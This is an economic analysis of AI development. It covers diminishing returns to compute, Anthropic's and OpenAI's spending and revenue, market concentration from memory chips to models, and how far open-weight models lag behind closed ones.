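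Some changes to the training method helped models approach the ceiling faster, while others raised the ceiling, as did using a larger model. A developer whose returns are falling can therefore start a new curve with a better method or a larger model, but can't tell from the old curve how much that would gain. The slope that Ord read from OpenAI's charts of o1 could come from any part of such a curve, which is another reason not to extrapolate it far.

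The researchers could predict the later part of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from its early part. That makes spending less risky, since a developer can stop when the next stage looks too expensive. But at a few dollars per GPU-hour, such a run costs a few hundred thousand dollars, which is tiny for a leading developer. It is unclear whether the same method works for runs thousands of times larger, or for projects where software can't check the answer.

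Reinforcement learning may also have seemed unusually cheap at first because developers started from a low base. If a developer spends $100 million on pre-training and $1 million on reinforcement learning, spending ten times as much on reinforcement learning adds only $9 million to the bill. The next tenfold increase adds $90 million, and the one after that adds $900 million. Even if each step improved the model equally, each dollar would buy a tenth as much improvement as in the step before.

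### What developers spend and earn

Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. That quarter's spending amounts to close to $40 billion a year, about 90 times the 2023 figure. Revenue has recently grown faster than this spending. The table combines the company's quarterly results with Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, which relies on projections reported before the share sale.

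| Period | Compute spending | Revenue | Compute per dollar of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | $6.8 billion | $4.5 billion | $1.51 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $5.6 billion | $11.6 billion | $0.48 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $9.8 billion | $17.0 billion | $0.58 |

In 2025, Anthropic spent more on compute than it earned in revenue. By the second quarter of 2026, it earned about $2.10 for each dollar it spent on compute. That average return fell in the third quarter, when Anthropic spent about $4.3 billion more on compute than in the second quarter and earned $5.4 billion more in revenue, or about $1.26 for each extra dollar.

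Part of the decline came from expensive short-term compute. Anthropic also lost about $600 million of revenue to price cuts on new models and contractual discounts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). These figures are no evidence that the extra computing was less productive. If anything, customers received more for each dollar they paid.

The quarterly comparison also mixes spending that earns money at different times. Serving customers brings in revenue immediately, while training may pay off in the next model or not at all. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025, $4.1 billion of the compute spending went to training and research and $2.7 billion to running models. A developer that doubles its training budget will therefore look less efficient for a while, even if the next model later earns it all back.

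Anthropic's profits are also hard to interpret. It made an operating loss in the third quarter after a profit of $974 million in the second, but about $2 billion of the third-quarter costs were non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding those charges and stock-based pay, its profit rose slightly while its margin fell from 19% to 15%. On that measure, the extra spending added much less profit than revenue.

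OpenAI's revenue has grown quickly too. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue was running at $2.1 billion a year at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 and $30 billion at the start of 2026. By August 2026 it had reached $105 billion. The total combines figures that are not fully comparable, because when customers buy tokens through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price and OpenAI counts only its share.

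Revenue growth is still fast but may have started to slow. Combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, then took about four months to double again. Anthropic's growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Revenue that kept growing 47% a quarter would still multiply almost fivefold in a year.

You and Bye distinguish two reasons why revenue grows: better models make new uses possible, and people gradually adopt uses that are already possible. They expect revenue to keep growing for some time even if models stopped improving, because many potential customers haven't adopted them yet. Rising revenue may therefore partly be the delayed return on an earlier training run, so it doesn't show that the latest one paid off.

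Revenue can also jump when a model crosses a capability threshold. ChatGPT turned a niche product into a business earning $1 billion a year, and You and Bye suggest that coding agents crossed another threshold around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. A model just below such a threshold might look like a poor investment even though a small further improvement would bring in a new group of customers. Any estimate of how many thresholds remain is a guess.

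Across the industry, investment still far exceeds revenue. Axios expected the largest cloud companies to spend nearly $700 billion in 2026, while You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market earns almost $200 billion a year. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because much of the equipment will last several years and cloud companies also use it for advertising, search and ordinary computing.

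If the equipment lasts five years, $700 billion of investment costs $140 billion a year, and $200 billion of revenue could cover that before running costs. But after five years of investment at that rate, the annual cost would reach $700 billion. Revenue would have to more than triple to match that, a smaller increase than in the past year but far from guaranteed. In June, Epoch AI projected that the investment of five large cloud companies would exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. After that, they would have to use savings, borrow or sell new shares to keep increasing investment.

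### When a larger training run pays

Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, combine scaling laws with a model of a profit-maximising company. The company chooses the model's size and the amount of training data, then sells tokens. Each customer buys only once the model is good enough for their purpose. A better model therefore attracts more customers and can sell at a higher price, but it costs more to train and run.

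In the model, quality is proportional to the number of parameters raised to a power of about 0.3. Since parameters and data grow together, ten times as much training compute multiplies quality by 10^0.15, or about 1.4. The effect on profit depends on how many customers are waiting for each level of quality. In the most favourable case the authors consider, the highest price customers will pay rises in proportion to quality. In a more cautious case, it rises with the logarithm of quality.

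A hypothetical company makes $10 billion before training costs, using a model that cost $1 billion to train and scores 10 on an arbitrary quality scale. Its next model would cost $10 billion to train. If running costs are negligible, profit before training costs rises with the square of the highest price. With the new model, that profit would reach $21.3 billion in the favourable case and $13.2 billion in the cautious one. The extra $9 billion of training would therefore add $11.3 billion or $3.2 billion, so the larger run pays for itself only in the favourable case.

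But if compute becomes ten times cheaper, the larger run costs only $0.9 billion more than the smaller one and is worth the extra money in both cases. This is why the best amount of training grows as chips and methods improve. Even with diminishing returns to compute, a developer can do better by training a larger model each year if the cost of compute falls quickly enough.

Hao and Merrill estimate how fast training spending could grow before it certainly exceeded the most profitable level. With compute per dollar growing 1.37-fold a year and better methods reducing the compute needed threefold, they put the limit at 4.11-fold a year in the cautious case and 7.59-fold in the favourable one. Their formula gives about 8.6 for the favourable case. Because training compute is growing fivefold a year, they conclude that developers are spending too much in the cautious case.

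That conclusion seems to mix two units. The limits apply to dollars, while the fivefold growth is in compute. If each dollar buys 1.37 times as much compute every year, fivefold growth in compute requires spending to grow by

5 / 1.37 ≈ 3.6-fold

This is below the limit even in the cautious case, which removes the paper's main reason for thinking that developers are spending too much when compute is the constraint. They could still be spending too much, because the limits are upper bounds and the most profitable growth could be slower.

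Two of the paper's warnings still hold after this correction. If chips stopped improving, fivefold growth in compute would require fivefold growth in spending, and the limit would fall to between 3-fold and about 4.7-fold. If a company had already used all the useful data, better chips would reduce the best training budget, because the company could do the same training run for less money and a larger run wouldn't help. Spending more would make sense only if the company found more data or a way to learn more from what it had.

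The paper also assumes that one company has the whole market. A company with rivals may train a new model mainly to keep its customers, which makes training worthwhile for the company even when the customers gain little. Competition can also force it to pass the gains on through lower prices. The paper leaves out both effects, so it is more useful for understanding what the return depends on than for deciding how much a particular developer should spend.

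### When intelligence is not the limit

In *Three theses on AI value capture*, the economists Garicano and Saa-Requejo doubt that customers have much use for additional intelligence. They argue that most organisations are short of the authority to change how people work, access to the right data, and the ability to overcome resistance. Replacing a six-month-old model with the newest one does little to provide any of these.

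Their example is a tax authority that wants to find fraud. Existing models can compare declarations and pick out suspicious ones. But officials must give legal grounds for every decision against a taxpayer, and the taxpayer can appeal. A better model may find a few more cases without making the legal process faster.

Hospitals offer a historical parallel. From 2009, the United States spent $27 billion to move medical records onto computers. More than a decade later, doctors were spending about half their day on the records and a quarter with patients. Garicano and Saa-Requejo also cite a 2026 survey that found AI agents still did less than 10% of the work in nearly all business functions.

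Returns diminish here because the inputs are badly balanced, as they were when Marshall's farmer ploughed a field repeatedly without manuring it. The remedy is to spend more on reorganising work, which may make a better model valuable again. If reorganisation takes years, some of the revenue from today's models will arrive long after developers have paid for them.

The Remote Labor Index can't settle this argument because it tests agents on freelance projects, which have a brief and a clear end product, and which the client has already decided to give to an outsider. A high score shows what agents can do once an organisation has made that decision. Better agents could still reduce the obstacle for a company, which can buy a finished project without redesigning its own departments, but they won't help a tax authority that has to defend its decisions in court.

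Prices are stronger evidence against the general claim. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare MiniMax M2.5, a popular Chinese open-weight model that cost $1.15 per million output tokens, with Claude Opus 4.6, which cost $25. Opus 4.6 leads by about eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or seven months of progress at the recent rate. Customers who chose it paid about 22 times as much per token for that lead, although some will also have paid for reliability, security or familiar tools. Anthropic gets most of its revenue from token use, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), so many customers evidently thought the difference was worth the price. Garicano and Saa-Requejo accept that programming is an exception, but regard it as a small part of the economy.

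## Whether the market is being shared or concentrated

When customers pay a large premium for the best model, a few developers can take most of the revenue even if many others are only months behind. Counting the companies that can build a good model therefore doesn't show who earns money from AI. Concentration also differs between the markets for memory, chip manufacture, chip design, cloud capacity, models and applications.

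### Concentration at each layer

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI). They square each firm's market share, in per cent, and add the results. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equally sized firms score 10 × 10² = 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equally sized firms that would have the same score. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

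High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has only three large suppliers, and there is good data on their market shares. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), SK Hynix had 64% of the market in the second quarter of 2025, Micron 21% and Samsung 15%. A year later, SK Hynix had 50%, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%.

2025: 64² + 21² + 15² = 4,762

2026: 50² + 33² + 18² = 3,913

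The HBM market is still highly concentrated, though it moved from the equivalent of 2.1 equal-sized firms to 2.6. Counterpoint expects Samsung to become the largest supplier in 2027, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese news report.

The table extends the calculation to other layers. The manufacturing shares come from TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). The cloud shares are the 2025 figures from Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), adjusted for the changes reported in Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026).

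| Layer | Main suppliers | HHI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HBM | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | 3,900 |
| All working memory (DRAM) | Samsung 38%, SK Hynix 25%, Micron 24%, CXMT 10% | 2,750 |
| Chip manufacture for other companies | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% | 5,350 |
| AI chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon | At least 1,600 |
| Cloud services | Amazon 26%, Microsoft about 20%, Google 16% | About 1,400 |
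| Models, by revenue | Anthropic about 33%, OpenAI about 20% | 1,500 to 3,700 |
| Open-weight models | At least five serious developers | No good data |
| Applications | Many | No good data |

The figure for chip design, 1,600, is a minimum because it is the square of the share held by Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips alone, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Including Nvidia's older chips would raise it.

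The figure for models is also rough. *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a SemiAnalysis article by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year in August 2026. You and Bye put the combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion, and cite an estimate of almost $200 billion for the whole generative AI market. The two developers' shares contribute about 1,500 to the index. The total would stay close to that if many small companies earned the rest, and would be 3,700 if one company earned all of it.

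Cloutier and colleagues call OpenAI and Anthropic a duopoly. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, counts four substantive providers of closed models. Both can be right, because four companies can have good models while two of them get most of the customers. In spring 2026 the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were within about four points of each other on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a gap of less than four months of progress at the recent rate.

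Chip manufacturing is becoming more concentrated, while the DRAM market is becoming less so. TSMC's share of manufacturing rose 5.5 percentage points to 69.9% in 2025, according to Nenni's *TSMC Extends Foundry Lead as AI Chip Demand Surges*, and has risen further since. The concentration index for all DRAM fell from about 3,110 to 2,750 in a year, partly because the Chinese manufacturer CXMT grew from 4% to 10% of the market.

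Of the layers with good data, cloud services are the least concentrated. Amazon's share fell by three percentage points in a year and Google's rose by three. Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* reports that CoreWeave, which had almost no cloud revenue two years earlier, joined the ten largest providers at the end of 2025. Anthropic and SpaceX joined the list in the third quarter of 2026. But these figures cover ordinary cloud services as well as AI, and Anthropic rents much of its capacity from other companies on the list.

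A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean a company faces rising costs. Quarterly spending on cloud services grew from $107 billion to $168 billion, so Amazon's cloud revenue grew by roughly 40% even as its share fell.

The index also depends on how the market is defined. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, forecasts a 44% share for TSMC in a wider market that includes companies making their own chips. In the market for the most advanced chips, TSMC has about 90%. Its share alone adds 1,900 points to the index in the wider market and 8,100 in the narrower one. AI developers need advanced chips, so the higher figure describes their position better.

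Applications are hard to separate from models. Anthropic has added most of its revenue since it released Claude Code, a programming assistant, in May 2025, and a subscription to Claude Code pays for both the assistant and the model behind it. Small companies can enter the market by building on a rented or downloaded model, but some then compete with the model's supplier.

### How far behind the followers are

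An open-weight model's lag is usually the time since a closed model first did as well. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated this lag from an index that puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

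Other estimates range from three to ten months. They include those in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag in months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 |
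| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability, best Chinese model | 3 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability, best American model | 6 |

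Some of the differences come from timing. An open model falls further behind every day until a better one replaces it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later. If such models came out every 90 days and were each 64 days behind at release, their average lag would be 64 + 45 = 109 days. Moonshot had unveiled the model on 23 October, according to Franzen (2026), *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Counting from that date instead of the weights release makes the initial lag 52 days.

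Closed models also improve in jumps, which makes lags imprecise. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, between GPT-5 (150.0 in August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5 in November 2025). The lag is five months counting from Gemini 3 Pro and eight counting from GPT-5. Kimi K2.6's score is also uncertain, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3, although much of that uncertainty probably affects all the models together.

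The estimated lag between open and closed models depends most on the tests used. Developers can train on problems that resemble a public benchmark, but can't easily do so for a private one. This would explain why open models look much closer to closed ones on public benchmarks. The lag also varies by subject, and testers disagree about how. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 in cybersecurity, which puts it closer to the frontier in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's results instead put open models further behind in cybersecurity than overall.

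All these estimates compare publicly available models. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that even if Anthropic finished training Mythos as early as mid-February, it released Fable just 114 days later. Followers also delay releases, but a closed developer can use its unreleased model for research in the meantime.

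### Is the gap closing?

Stewart reports that Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag grew slightly between October 2025 and May 2026. AISI's estimate for cybersecurity, however, was between six and ten months through most of 2025 and then fell. Cloutier and colleagues found a much clearer trend toward a shorter lag. They divided language models into three eras and measured how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. Open models needed about 17 months to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5.

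However, the leaders also sped up, releasing a new model every 213 days on average in the first era, every 120 days in the second and every 51 days in the third. Open models therefore took about 2.4 release cycles to catch up in the first era, 2.2 in the second and 2.9 in the third. They now match a given model much sooner, but the leaders still release at least as many new models in that time as before.

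Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) offers more support for convergence. It estimates that the length of the tasks open models can finish doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. Open models were 4.4 months behind, so at those rates they would catch up in about 11 months. The forecast is bold because it depends on a small difference between two fitted growth rates, and a single new method could let closed models move ahead again.

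### What keeps followers close

Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). If rising costs were holding the leaders back, followers such as Moonshot should have had spare capacity for the customers the leaders couldn't serve.

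Companies that host open models may have taken on some of the demand that the leaders couldn't meet. Fireworks, one of these companies, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August. Cloutier and colleagues say that was twice the volume OpenAI was handling at the end of March through its API, the service that lets other companies' programs use its models. But Fireworks needs the same kinds of chips as everyone else, so its growth doesn't show that its costs are lower than the leaders'.

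Followers need to save a lot of compute to stay so close. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. In *Meek Models*, better hardware, better methods and larger budgets together multiply a leading developer's effective compute 14-fold a year. A rival that used the same methods with a tenth of the compute would be behind by

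ln 10 / ln 14 ≈ 0.87 years, or about ten and a half months

A four-month lag corresponds to only a 2.4-fold difference in effective compute, so the rival must get about four times as much from each unit of compute as the leader does. On private benchmarks, where the lag is eight to ten months, it needs only 1.1 to 1.7 times as much. The calculation is rough because the 14-fold rate comes from a model and the tenfold gap is in total spending, not in the size of training runs. But it suggests that most of the followers' apparent efficiency advantage disappears on tests they couldn't prepare for.

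Published methods can explain part of the remaining advantage. Within months of OpenAI releasing o1, its first reasoning model, several developers had built reasoning models of their own. DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI's speculative guess is that o1 took ten times as many. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* attributes Moonshot's more recent success to scaling known approaches to data, algorithms and tools.

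Published methods are not the whole explanation. If they were, the followers could skip most research, but MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. The leaders can also copy the followers' published methods, so these methods do not narrow a tenfold compute gap.

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, helps followers more than leaders because leaders have no stronger model to copy. DeepSeek's experiments with R1 show how well distillation can work and where it stops working. The company trained smaller models on R1's outputs and compared their scores with R1's on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

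| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI concludes from this and other patchy evidence that distillation can probably reduce the compute needed by a factor of several, but not by a factor of ten. That is close to the fourfold advantage in the calculation above. Distillation also doesn't need much data. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 needs about 4 billion tokens, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Fast Company Middle East reports an allegation that someone sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to distil it. At 10,000 tokens an answer, those prompts would have produced more than a billion tokens.

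A follower that relied on distillation should do well on the kinds of problems whose answers it copied, do worse on broad knowledge, and stay behind the teacher model. The gap between scores on public and private benchmarks fits this pattern, but ordinary training for the public benchmarks could also explain it. The leaders could test the explanation better by keeping a strong model private for a year. Followers' progress should slow if they depend on that model's outputs, but hardly change if they mostly depend on published research.

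A rich backer's support for a model shows in the backer's finances. A company with large profits elsewhere can fund a model that loses money, and may give the weights away to attract customers to its other products. Amazon can afford to do this with Ergo, and Franzen also mentions strong models from Meta and the phone maker Xiaomi. Such backing makes supply less dependable, because a company can change its mind. Epoch AI notes that Meta argued for open models in 2024 and later backed away, while Baidu moved from closed models to open ones.

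On this evidence, followers are close to the leaders more because of distillation and published methods than because the leaders' costs are rising. Backers mainly affect how many companies can afford to follow. Following is also getting more expensive, since Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and its predecessors had 1 trillion. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for K3, up from $4 for K2.6, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models.

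### Close in capability, far apart in revenue

Open-weight models have won a large share of use in some places, but each token can bring in very little revenue. If Fireworks earned an average of 20 cents per million tokens, its 40 trillion tokens a day would bring in $8 million a day, or $2.9 billion a year, which is less than a twentieth of Anthropic's revenue. The 20 cents is an assumption, but even at $1 per million tokens, Fireworks would bring in less than a quarter of Anthropic's revenue.

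The developer of an open model may not receive that money either. Anyone with enough chips can host the model, so hosts compete on price and the developer earns only what its own service or licence brings in. Krywko says Moonshot gains reach, because other companies' computers can run K3 when Moonshot's are full. This helps a developer short of chips find users, but it also lets those users avoid paying the developer.

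A higher benchmark score doesn't guarantee more customers. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on the benchmarks Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they prefer Fable for their daily work. They attribute this preference to Anthropic's products, such as Claude Code, and say benchmarks are an imperfect measure of real work.

Open models have less of a price advantage when their performance is close to that of the leading models. Artificial Analysis found that an average task in its tests cost $0.94 with the open model Kimi K3, $1.04 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 with Claude Opus 4.8. The weaker open model GLM-5.2 cost $0.32, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.04. A customer who switches from GPT-5.6 Sol to K3 saves about a tenth, while one who can manage with DeepSeek saves 96%. Open models seem to compete most strongly for work that doesn't need the best model.

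Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* predicts that open models will gain share in repetitive automation for this reason, and argues that the long-term contest depends more on economics than on ability. If revenue stays with the leaders, they can buy more compute, and the tenfold gap may grow. Followers would then need larger savings to stay only four months behind.

### Who gets the profit

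Memory manufacturers have gained far more from the AI boom than model developers have. In the third quarter of 2026, DRAM revenue was about $150 billion higher than a year earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned roughly $26 billion a quarter at their August rate, so they can't have paid for most of the increase. Cloud companies ordering ahead of demand paid for much of it, as did people buying phones and PCs.

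TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* forecasts that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron will make about $1.7 trillion in operating profit from DRAM between 2026 and 2028. That averages about $570 billion a year, more than five times the two AI developers' annual revenue in August.

These profits rose while the memory market was becoming less concentrated. Ricardo's theory of rent allows for this, because a thousand landlords can all earn rent if good land is scarce. Flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, has more large manufacturers than HBM. Its revenue rose about 400% in a year while shipments rose 14% (Choi, 2026, *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*), so its average price was multiplied by about 5 / 1.14 = 4.4, almost the same as for DRAM. This suggests that the shortage mattered more than the number of sellers.

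TSMC, by contrast, dominates its market far more than any memory manufacturer does, but Zeng reports that it raised wafer prices by only a little over 5%. Nenni adds that TSMC plans to charge about 50% more for its newest type of wafer than for the previous one, though part of that may reflect higher costs and better chips. A company in TSMC's position has a reason to limit its prices, since very high ones would encourage its customers to pay for a rival's factories. A high HHI therefore suggests that a supplier could charge more, but doesn't show that it already does.

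As with compute, long contracts can make a memory shortage harder on smaller buyers. About half of DRAM purchases are under long-term agreements that cap the price, according to a South Korean news report, *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026). TechInsights says such agreements are becoming more common among large buyers. Scarcity can therefore bring profit to several memory manufacturers while giving the largest cloud companies and developers an advantage over smaller rivals.

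### What market shares could reveal by 2030

A shrinking lag between the leaders and their rivals would support the view that rivals catch up, but only if it shrank on private benchmarks and the rivals still had much less compute. If the rivals had bought as many chips as the leaders, the shorter lag would be weak evidence of diminishing returns. If that view is right, customers should also pay a smaller premium for the best models, and OpenAI and Anthropic should together earn less than half of the market's revenue.

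The main new DRAM factories should open in 2028, according to 凤凰网. If companies can expand the supply of scarce inputs, memory profits should then fall while shipments grow. The effect on the number of model developers is less clear. Cheaper memory also helps the leaders, so the market for models could still be concentrated.

Concentration would seem more likely to last if the compute gap widened beyond tenfold and the lag grew with it, or if followers kept pace on benchmarks but couldn't earn enough to train their next models. More developers would then keep their weights private or drop out. Published lags could then be misleading, because the leaders might keep their best models for their own use. Tracking how long leaders take to release a finished model would become as important as tracking how long rivals take to match it.
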